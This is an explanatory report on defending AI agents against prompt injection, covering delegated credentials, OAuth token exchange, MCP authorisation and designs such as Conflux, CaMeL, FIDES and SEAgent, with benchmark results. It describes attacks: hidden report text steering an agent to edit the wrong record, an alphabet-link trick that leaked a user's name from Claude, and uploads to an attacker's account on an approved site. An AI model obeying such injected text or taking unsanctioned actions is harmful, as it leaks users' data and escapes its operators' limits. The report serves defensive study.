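Dantuluri and Sundi compared shared and narrowed credentials in 2,000 simulated delegations, in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 when authority was narrowed at each step of the delegation. These numbers follow largely from the set-up, in which the shared credential opened everything and each narrowed grant fitted its task exactly. Few companies have a credential that broad, and none could write grants that precise for every task. The simulation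 is more useful for showing that a shared credential reaches more whenever the company connects another system to it, while a narrowed grant still covers only its task.

Strict reduction prevents some legitimate work. An HR agent couldn't tell employees how much leave they have left unless each had permission to read their own leave record, so the company has to define permissions more finely. Similarly, if the company wants read-only staff to report mistakes in the phone number, it could let them propose a change for Maria to approve.

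Each time one agent hands work to another, something has to determine which permissions to pass on. If agent A's model makes that choice, a hijacked A can give agent B every permission A holds. The company therefore needs to set the limit on what A can pass to B, the first hop, outside the model.

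## Separate identities and short-lived credentials for agents

The service that issues an agent's tokens can limit what the agent has access to. The company gives each agent its own identity, and the service issues a token that names both the agent and the person it is working for, covers only the current task and expires soon afterwards. A hijacked model can still request more access, but an ordinary program approves or rejects the request.

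### The overlap of three sets of permissions

Under this approach, an agent can take an action only if the user has permission for it, the agent has permission for it, and the task needs it:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the task needs

Suppose Maria asks a records agent to update the billing address in record 4417. The table shows how the rule applies to five actions in the customer database.

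| Action | Maria may | Agent may | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read record 4417 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change the address in record 4417 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change the address in record 4418 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Issue a refund | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Merge duplicate records | No | Yes | No | Refused |

An agent using Maria's login could take four of these actions, and an agent limited only by its own permissions could take a different set of four. Requiring both Maria and the agent to have permission leaves three actions, and also limiting the agent to the task leaves two. If Maria's read-only colleague made the same request, the agent could only read record 4417.

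Administrators can set the agent's permissions and Maria's permissions in advance. The permissions a task needs change with every request, so something has to turn Maria's request into a list of them. If the model that reads the report does this, hidden text in the report could make it add record 4418 to the list. A company that can't set permissions for each request still benefits from the other two limits, because the agent can't issue refunds and Maria can't use it to merge records.

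The rule also treats Maria as the only person behind the request, although a stricter version would count everyone whose text influenced the action, including the report's author.

### Token exchange, step by step

The main published way to name a user and an agent in one token is older than today's agents. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define it in a standard known as RFC 8693, which the IETF published in January 2020. The exchange takes place at an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. For Maria's request, it could work like this:

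1. Maria signs in, and the agent software receives a token that identifies her. This is the subject token. It can include a "may_act" claim (a claim is a labelled statement inside a token) naming the records agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The agent software obtains a second token, the actor token, which identifies the agent.
3. The agent software sends both tokens to the authorisation server. It names the customer database as the target and asks for certain scopes, which are labels for types of access. It should also prove its own identity, because otherwise anyone who stole Maria's token could exchange it for others.
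4. The authorisation server validates both tokens. It applies the company's policy to decide whether this agent may act for Maria, and with which scopes.
5. The server issues a new token, normally with a stated lifetime.
6. The agent software attaches the new token to its call, and the database checks it.

The new token might contain these claims:

| Claim | Value | What it tells the database |
|---|---|---|
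| sub (subject) | Maria | Whom the agent is acting for |
| act (actor) | records-agent | Who is using the token |
| aud (audience) | customer-database | Which system should accept it |
| scope | records:read, address:write | What type of access it gives |
| exp (expiry) | 10:01 | When it stops working |

The company can apply the overlap rule at step 4, but the standard doesn't require it to. Jones and colleagues define how to request and receive a token, and leave the policy to whoever runs the server. A server that gave the agent all of Maria's permissions would still comply with the standard.

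An agent that requests one token for several systems can also get more access than its task needs. Suppose an agent has to read mail and write to the customer database. If it requests one token with "read" and "write" scopes for both systems, it is asking for four kinds of access, including sending mail. Two separate tokens, one to read mail and one to write to the database, would give it only the access it needs.

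An exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so revoking Maria's token doesn't automatically cancel the agent's. Suppose the server issues the agent a one-hour token at 10:00 and the company disables Maria's account at 10:05. Unless the company has built a way to pass on the revocation, the agent can keep working in her name until 11:00. With one-minute tokens, like the one in one of the standard's examples, the agent would lose access by 10:06, provided the server refused to issue another.

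An agent that works for eight hours on one-minute tokens needs 480 of them. In a test by Dantuluri and Sundi, each token exchange took about 5.4 microseconds on a laptop, so 480 would take less than 3 milliseconds. Real exchanges also cross a network, but the delay would usually be small compared with the time the model takes to respond. The larger burden is running another critical service, because agents stop working when the token service fails.

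The agent also needs to prove its identity at step 3 without a permanent secret that a thief could copy. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities, as one option. The platform running the agent can verify the program and supply and automatically replace its credentials, so nobody has to paste a long-lived key into a configuration file.

### What delegation and impersonation leave in the log

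If the agent software sends only Maria's token, with no actor token, this is impersonation, and the database can't distinguish the agent from Maria. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that the agent is acting for her.

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent to the server | Subject token | Subject token and actor token |
| Names in the new token | Maria | Maria, with records-agent as the actor |
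| What the database can log | Maria updated record 4417 | records-agent updated record 4417 for Maria |
| Whose permissions the database can look up | Maria's | Maria's and the agent's |

When an agent impersonates Maria, the authorisation server can still restrict the token's scope and lifetime. The main drawback is that an investigator would need that server's records to tell whether Maria or the agent made a change.

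Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee a better log. The authorisation server may still issue a token that names only Maria. If the token does include an "act" claim, the database's developer still has to make the database log that claim as well as the user's name.

The claim can also record a chain of agents. If agent A hands the job to agent B, the token can name B as the current actor, with A nested inside. But under the standard, a system deciding whether to allow a call must ignore the earlier actors, who are listed for information only. The database therefore can't refuse B's call on the ground that A lacked permission. The authorisation server has to reduce the scope when B exchanges A's token, because the chain only records an escalation and does not prevent it.

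Even a complete log doesn't prove that Maria wanted the change. If a hidden paragraph in the report made the agent edit record 4418, the log would still show that records-agent made the edit on Maria's behalf. That is more useful than her name alone, because the investigator would know to check the agent's inputs.

### Which standards companies can use now

By late 2026, companies could use published standards for much of the work of giving agents separate identities and short-lived credentials, but the standards specifically for agents acting on people's behalf were mostly still drafts.

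| Work | Status in late 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published standard since January 2020 | A token that can name both user and agent |
| MCP authorisation rules | Revised and published in July 2026, optional for developers | Tokens that work at only one server |
| MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable extension since June 2026, off by default | Central control over which servers employees can connect to |
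| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) | IETF working-group draft | The grant that the MCP extension uses |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Individual's draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 | A consistent way to describe agents acting for users |
| NIST demonstration project | Planned | Worked examples for companies |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so the rule that ties each token to one server applies only where developers choose to support authorisation. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing the agent's token to another service. The server must use a separate token for that service. The document recommends short token lifetimes but does not require them.

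According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision requires agent software to check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response includes that information. It also bars the software from reusing its registration credentials with a different authorisation server. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six authorisation refinements and finds no fundamentally new concepts among them. The refinements make it harder to confuse one server with another, but they don't reduce the agent's access at the correct server.

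Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a rollout of the revision across the company's products on the day of its publication, and put downloads of MCP's development kits at more than 400 million a month. Downloads don't show whether developers follow the security rules, though. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers that Zhou's team tested had at least one authentication flaw. The study predates the July revision, but a new rule won't help at a server whose developer ignored the earlier ones.

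Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets a company's identity provider (the service that handles employee logins) decide which MCP servers each person can connect to. This addresses employees clicking "Allow All", as one did before the Vercel breach. MCP.Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) lists Okta, Claude and the code editor VS Code among the products that support the extension.

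InfoQ (2026) describes employees inheriting access to the servers their organisation has approved. This stops an employee from connecting an unknown presentation tool, but if the IT department approves broad scopes for everyone, every employee's agent gets the same excess permissions.

According to the extension's documentation, revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately, but this may be true only for new tokens. In the documented flow, the identity provider checks its policy when it issues the grant, and the agent software then uses a token from the MCP server's own authorisation server. A token issued just before the revocation could therefore keep working until it expires.

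The grant, ID-JAG, builds on token exchange. Parecki (2026) sets it out in an IETF draft. WorkOS, which sells login software, noted that the draft had reached revision 4 on 21 May but had not become a standard, so companies that turn on the extension are relying on a specification that could still change.

McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to use the "act" claim across different kinds of token, or to record what type of entity the actor is. Two products could therefore both support delegation and still be unable to process each other's tokens. McGuinness proposes a common format, but the document is an individual's draft, which has no formal standing at the IETF.

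NIST has moved slowly since its February concept paper. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk listed for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). It has not yet produced a draft project description.

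The concept paper proposes a practice guide with example set-ups built from commercial products. The first phase would exclude agents from untrusted sources outside the company. NIST already considers OAuth and SPIFFE suitable foundations for agents inside a company, so the main thing missing is instructions for combining them.

### What governments advise

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend building each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. They also say the organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed.

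A company needs an inventory of its agents before it can do this, and 1Password's survey suggests that many don't have one.

The agencies also want credentials to expire when the job is complete. An agent should have to obtain a credential at the time it takes a high-impact action. If an agent passes authority to another without specific approval, that authority should have an expiry time and the chain of grants should be recorded.

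The document's most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out Maria's agent and any agent that handles payments. But the document also includes controls for high-impact actions, so it is evidently meant for organisations that go further, too. It also recommends starting with low-risk tasks and increasing access in phases, which suggests that the restriction is for organisations that haven't yet tested their controls.

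The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the co-authors, published separate interim advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The August advice is less restrictive about which tasks organisations may give agents. It recommends that organisations decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they can accept, then apply stronger controls to riskier uses.

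Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC counts every credential available to an agent as part of the agent's blast radius. These credentials include API keys, OAuth grants, logged-in sessions and SSH keys for remote access to servers. The blast radius can be much wider than the agent's job suggests, for example when an agent assigned to edit one customer record runs on a laptop that also holds an administrator's cloud key.

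The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest viable lifetime. It also suggests using a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential to each request after the request leaves the agent. An attacker who hijacks the agent then has no credential to copy, but can still send requests through the proxy until somebody stops the agent.

Organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending the program. If the records agent has its own identity instead of using Maria's login, the company can disable that identity without locking her out. The company must also cancel any tokens that might have been copied, as Context.ai's users discovered after it shut down its systems. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are available to intervene.

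The May guidance goes furthest in asking organisations to verify identity and authorisation for every request. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, published by the authorisation vendor Permit.io, calls this the guidance's most difficult control. It argues that most organisations can issue credentials and grant coarse-grained permissions, but very few can evaluate each request as it happens. Permit.io has an interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with Mellafe Zuvic's finding that three common agent frameworks lacked such a check by default.

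### Where identity-based limits fall short

A token's scopes are usually broader than the task. In the example, "address:write" would let the agent change any customer's address, so the token alone wouldn't protect record 4418. Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each scope to the service that uses it. The database's developer could create a scope for a single record, but would have to build and maintain it.

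Defenders of the approach can reply that the scope is only one check. The database can also look up whether Maria may change that particular record, and MCP lets a server work out the required scopes from the arguments in a call. Dantuluri and Sundi also point to macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove. The agent software could add "record 4417 only" before handing the token to another agent. The system that receives the token still has to understand and enforce the restriction.

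It is also hard to know in advance which permissions a task will need, a problem Booth and colleagues left open. In MCP, if a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can refuse the call and name the missing scope. The agent software then requests a new token that includes it.

The new request covers the new scope and all the scopes the software asked for earlier. An agent that starts with permission to read files, then needs to write one and later delete one, ends up with a token for all three, which it may keep after the deletion. Carrying scopes forward avoids repeated interruptions, but it lets access build up during a session, much as an employee's access builds up over a career.

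A company can limit the build-up by starting a new session for each task. It can also set the authorisation server to refuse requests for permissions outside the overlap between the user's and the agent's. An injected instruction could still make the records agent request permission to issue refunds, but the server would refuse the request even if Maria approved it. For permissions inside the overlap, her approval might be the only remaining check, and users accept nearly all the prompts they see.

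Some older systems, such as a database that accepts only a username and password, can't read a token naming Maria and her agent. The company can put a gateway in front of the database, which checks the token and then logs in with a service account. This brings back a broad, long-lived credential, though in one guarded place instead of on every agent's machine. The database's log will show only the service account, so the gateway has to keep its own record of which user and agent made each request.

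MCP has a similar exception for servers that run on the same machine as the agent and exchange data with it directly. These servers should take their credentials from the environment instead of following the authorisation rules. Environment variables are what the Amazon Q flaw exposed. A company could therefore follow the rules at every remote server and still have permanent keys on its developers' laptops.

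Finally, a hijacked agent can misuse a narrow, valid token without stealing anything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it might do there. The overlap rule shares this weakness with capabilities and ScopeGate, since it would allow a false address for the right customer. A short token lifetime doesn't help either, because the agent gets a new token whenever it needs one.

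Binding a token to the agent's identity protects against a thief who copies the token and uses it elsewhere. Dantuluri and Sundi built a program that issues and checks such tokens. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design. But a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the agent's identity, which someone who controls the agent's machine may be able to do.

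Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask how much damage the attacker can still do. If the company enforces limits on individual records, the attacker can damage only record 4417. A hijacked agent could do far more damage with Maria's login. One false address can still be expensive if the customer is large. To catch it, the company has to check the address itself, for example against one the customer has already confirmed.

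## Rules enforced outside the model

A narrow token limits which records a hijacked agent can change, but it doesn't show whose text led to the change. A company can add rules that depend on where text came from and enforce them in ordinary software. The software applies the rules whatever the model writes, so an attacker can't get round them just by wording an injection more persuasively.

The simplest such rule needs no tracking, because the company just avoids giving one agent certain kinds of access together.

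### Three kinds of access to keep apart

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advised people who connect tools themselves to remove at least one of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A supplier can fix a leak in its own product, but it can't protect a user who pairs its mail tool with somebody else's web tool.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea from stealing data to changing things. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

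- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Maria's agent reads a customer's report (A), opens the customer database (B) and edits a record (C), so under Meta's rule somebody has to approve the edit. Under Willison's rule, the agent could work without approval if it had no mail or web access, although the report could still make it write a false address. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because it covers this kind of harm.

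He then objected, in an addition he posted to a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do damage if outsiders' text can make it change things. Meta could reply that any system worth protecting counts as sensitive under B, but then few agents would have only A and C.

The rule forbids some of the most popular uses of agents unless a person supervises them. An email assistant that reads new mail, looks things up in old mail and sends replies has all three properties. Meta suggests letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or having the user check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the traveller's details has to ask before each booking. A coding agent that can change production systems must not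 read text from outsiders unless a person has cleared that text. Meta concedes that the rule fits badly where approval would be disruptive or ineffective, as in a background process. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices overnight and pays them is a likely example.

Splitting the work into stages can help. Meta would let an agent browse the web and then open internal systems in the same session, provided the agent permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens those systems.

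Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he praises ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says injected text can still affect the answers, and that the mode is for people at higher risk because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

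It is hard to find every way that data can leave, though. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out its user's name by following the links. He also got the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

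In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor found a different way to get data out of Claude Cowork, an agent that could contact only approved sites. Anthropic's own site was approved, so an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there, using the attacker's key. A list of approved sites therefore protects little if outsiders can have accounts on them.

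Better models may eventually make the rule unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack its models in Claude Code, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automatic reviewer on. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any reviewer could catch a malicious package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of running its tests. The adaptive attacks that beat the same models in Gray Swan's tests support his caution.

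### Conflux and the people behind an action

The Rule of Two treats all untrusted text alike. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a rule that depends on who wrote the text and what that person is allowed to do. The rule allows an action only if Maria, her agent and everyone whose text influenced the action all have permission to take it.

By their definition, an action escalates privilege if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for it when it runs. The rule that prevents this is:

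allow action a only if P(u, a) is true for every u in the decision context

P(u, a) means that principal u has permission for action a. The decision context is the recorded set of people and agents whose information reached the action. The permissions come from the company's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write a separate policy for the agent.

In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the remediation status (progress on fixing a problem) from a report that Ben wrote.

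1. Ava's request puts her in the decision context.
2. The agent reads the report, which adds Ben.
3. The model proposes changing the status to the value in the report.
4. The software looks up whether Ava and Ben may each update customer records.
5. If both may, the update goes ahead. If Ben may only read the records, the software refuses it, even though Ava could have made the same change herself.

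Ben supplied only one value and didn't choose the tool or the record, but he still counts because the value affects what the agent writes. The result depends on where the report's text came from:

| Source of the report | Decision context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who may update records | Ava and Ben | Allowed |
| Ben, who may only read them | Ava and Ben | Refused |
| Ben, who copied a paragraph from a customer | Ava, Ben and the customer | Refused |
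| Nobody knows | Unknown | Refused |

The software can enforce the rule without recognising an attack. If Ben's report contained a hidden instruction to delete the record, the software would check whether Ava and Ben each have permission to delete records. If both do, the deletion would go ahead, because the rule doesn't stop people from misusing permissions they already have.

Adding a person to the decision context can only reduce what the agent may do, so the order of its tasks matters. Suppose Ava asks the agent to summarise Ben's report and to make a change that Ben isn't allowed to make. The agent can do both if it makes the change first, but if it reads the report first, Ben is added to the context and the software blocks the change.

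Maria's task has no such solution, because the new address is in the report. The customer who wrote the report presumably has no permission to edit the company's database, so the rule would block a correct address as well as a false one.

### Why the text alone isn't enough

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also give a short proof that a defence needs information from outside the model. The proof covers deterministic defences, which always make the same decision given the same information, when their only inputs are the text and the user's request.

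1. Take two cases in which the model receives exactly the same text and the user makes exactly the same request.
2. In one case, somebody with permission for the requested action wrote the document. In the other, somebody without permission wrote it.
3. The defence sees the same information both times, so it has to make the same decision.
4. If it allows the action, it allows something unauthorised in the second case. If it refuses, it blocks legitimate work in the first.

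The paper's proof shows that no such defence can block every unauthorised action and still allow every authorised one. Training a better model doesn't remove this limit, because the defence needs to know who wrote the document, and the text doesn't contain that information. The paper's stated conclusion is stronger, that no such defence can guarantee that an agent never takes an unauthorised action, but it acknowledges elsewhere that a defence that refuses everything would provide that guarantee.

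Siu and colleagues illustrate the same point with an instruction to delete a file, which may be routine tidying if it comes from the user and sabotage if it comes from a web page. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't show how often it occurs. Many injections are recognisable from their wording, so trained models can resist most of them.

Permissions alone aren't enough either. If Ava may both approve and reject a refund, her permissions don't show which one she wants. The model still has to choose an action, and the software can only allow or block it.

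### What the Conflux theorem assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule never lets through an action that escalates privilege, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. **Complete checking.** Every action covered by the rule passes through the software that applies it.
2. **Accurate records of influence.** The records name everyone whose input affected the action. That includes anyone who influenced the choice of tool or recipient, or who controlled which messages reached the model. Copied text keeps its original authors.
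3. **Correct software.** The program applies the rule as written.
4. **The same action and current permissions.** The action that runs is the one the software checked, and nobody can change the permissions between the last check and the action.
5. **Known authors.** The decision context contains at least one principal and no unknown ones.

Accurate records are the hardest requirement to meet, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call the assumption that records are accurate the most contestable. If Ava pastes an attacker's paragraph into a new document and the system lists only her as the author, the decision context omits the attacker. They also describe an attacker who controls a message gateway and withholds one colleague's warning while delivering another's approval. The records correctly name the author of the approval, but not the attacker, whose choice of messages changed the model's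 decision.

It is also difficult to check every action when agents can run scripts, because a script may take many actions without a check. By contrast, a company can ensure that all authors are known by refusing any action with an unknown author. This is safe, but it could stop a lot of work in a company with old shared files.

Even if all five assumptions hold, the theorem leaves out some of the harm that companies worry about most. It doesn't cover messages, which separate visibility and consent checks are supposed to handle, so it doesn't rule out an agent emailing the customer list to a stranger. It also covers only which types of action are allowed, not their details. If Ben may update customer records, the theorem doesn't rule out that he enters a false value.

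The experiments provide little evidence of how well Conflux would work in practice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data. The researchers acknowledge that the runs were read-only, so they don't test whether the defence stops harmful actions or how much legitimate work it blocks.

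The researchers also used software to search small artificial models of the defence for violations. In a separate test without a language model, they applied three ways of recording influence to 351 invented cases of delegated work. In 208 of these cases, the work could be done safely, and in 48 a careless rule would have allowed an attack.

| Who goes into the decision context | Average number of people | Safe tasks wrongly refused | Attacks allowed |
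|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.0 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who could have written the text | 8.6 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Only those who verifiably contributed | 3.1 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

If a company knows who can edit a document but not who did, it has to assume that anyone with edit access may have influenced it. In this test, that assumption blocked 17% of the safe tasks. The invented cases can't predict the rate in a real company, but they show that better records of authorship could reduce refusals without allowing more attacks.

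### Three ways to track outsiders' text

Earlier designs track less than Conflux does, and their developers have published more test results.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. A planning model writes the whole plan in advance from the user's request, without access to the files' contents, so a hidden instruction in Maria's report can't add an email to the plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the files and extracts values such as an address. Software then carries out the plan and checks each value's origin against the company's policies.

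The attacker can still change the values used in the agent's plan. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, so CaMeL followed its plan but gave the attacker access. A policy against using IDs from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have denied the daughter access.

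Microsoft researchers describe a system called FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ava, Ben and Maria may read one document, and Ben, Maria and a contractor may read another, only Ben and Maria may read a summary of both.

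Like CaMeL, FIDES can hide untrusted text from the planning model. Suppose a user wants three emails summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. The planning model sees only a name that stands for the emails, has a second model summarise them, and sends the summary without reading it. An attacker could spoil the summary but couldn't change the recipient. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model open the emails if it needs to. From then on, FIDES treats the model's decisions as untrusted and refuses consequential actions, such as making a payment.

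Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework, meaning that the model can't override its rules. They label each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and how trustworthy and private its output is. SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and checks it for forbidden patterns. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted external source to a tool that makes moderately or highly sensitive changes. The path can run through several agents, so the rule also covers an agent that gets another to act for it. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so leaving out a rule can let an attack through.

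*Progent* (2025) takes an approach closer to ScopeGate's, with rules about which tools and arguments an agent may use. A language model can write these rules for each request and revise them during the task. To revise them, it uses one prompt to decide whether a tool's result calls for a change and another to write the new rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an attacker would have to fool the model at both steps, but that the defence still relies on a model to ignore instructions in untrusted results. Writing the rules by hand avoids this risk, but people also make mistakes when writing them.

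### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in May 2025 with GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, none did, but the agents completed fewer tasks even when nobody was attacking them:

| Type of task | No checks | Checks added to an ordinary agent | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
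| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks failed because the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Once the agent had read the file, the software treated its later decisions as untrusted and refused the payment. Hiding text from the planning model recovered part of the loss in every category except travel, where GPT-4o often had trouble working with the hidden text.

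Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss of completed tasks under defences such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% on AgentDojo. But they consider that comparison unfair because researchers had counted a task as failed if the defended agent needed any human approval, while letting the undefended agent take every action without approval. In practice, many companies require approval for consequential actions.

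In tests published in February 2026, they therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the rules so that it can take them into account. The table shows their results with GPT-5.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed for completed tasks |
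|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| Asks only when a check fails | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks without approval as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. With GPT-4o, it completed only 42.5% without approval, so the loss in completed tasks seems to depend heavily on how well the model plans. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better still.

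With GPT-4o, the extra planning made PRUDENTIA roughly four to ten times as expensive per task as the agent that asks only when a check fails, though the average cost was still under 7 cents. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce it.

Ji and colleagues report even better results for SEAgent, published in January 2026. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against it, compared with 39% against an undefended agent. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, SEAgent's overall accuracy was 68.3%, close to the undefended agent's 73.0%. On tasks with two tools, however, SEAgent's accuracy was only 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended agent.

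The SEAgent paper measured security and usefulness on different benchmarks, so the results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent would block. It also tested SEAgent's usefulness with several agents, but with the security rules off. In a version of API-Bank that put each task into a single request, the rules wrongly blocked only two tasks, probably because few of the benchmark's tasks combine text from outsiders with sensitive changes. That combination makes AgentDojo's banking tasks difficult.

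### Strict and loose tracking

In all of these designs, once a model has read an outsider's text, the software can't reliably tell which of the model's later decisions the text affected. Strict tracking treats them all as affected, which is safe but blocks legitimate work. Loose tracking treats some as unaffected, and an attack can get through if that is wrong.

Suppose the report in Maria's file store comes from a customer and contains both a new billing address and a hidden instruction to email out the company's contacts. The designs would probably handle it as follows:

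| Design | Emailing the contacts | Writing the address from the report |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Not in the plan | Allowed, unless a policy requires a trusted address |
| FIDES | Refused if the model has read the report, and otherwise not in the plan | Allowed if the policy accepts an untrusted address |
| SEAgent | Depends on the file store's label | Depends on the file store's label |
| Conflux | Outside the theorem, and left to other checks | Refused, because the customer may not edit records |

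None of them can distinguish a correct address from a false one, so a design that lets Maria finish her task without help also lets an attacker choose the address.

SEAgent labels tools, not individual documents, so its result depends on one label for the whole file store. If the company marks the store as external and untrusted, the agent can't use a colleague's report to make a sensitive change, but marking it as trusted means the customer's report is trusted too. A similar problem arose in the API-Bank test, where both wrongly blocked tasks used Wikipedia, which Ji and colleagues had labelled untrusted. They suggest labelling it trusted in real use, which would unblock the tasks but let anyone who can edit Wikipedia influence the agent.

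As a compromise, FIDES can limit how much information from an outsider's text reaches the planning model. If a user wants the agent to add any meeting requested by email to a calendar, the second model can return "yes" or "no" to indicate whether an email contains a request. That answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction. An attacker can still cause a false "yes", but the planning model has already set the action that follows each answer.

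Small choices can still add up. A choice among 26 letters carries about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), and Paul's attack on Claude extracted a name through a series of such choices. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in FIDES, which controls where data goes but doesn't stop someone from inferring limited information from the sequence of tools the agent uses.

The remaining option is to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks that each require a consequential action. An agent that reads the email as untrusted text has to ask for approval ten times. PRUDENTIA can ask the user once to vouch for the whole email and then do all ten tasks. If an attacker has added an eleventh task, the user has only that one chance to notice it. When Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in their tests, they assumed that the user would refuse anything malicious,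 but most of Claude Code's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.
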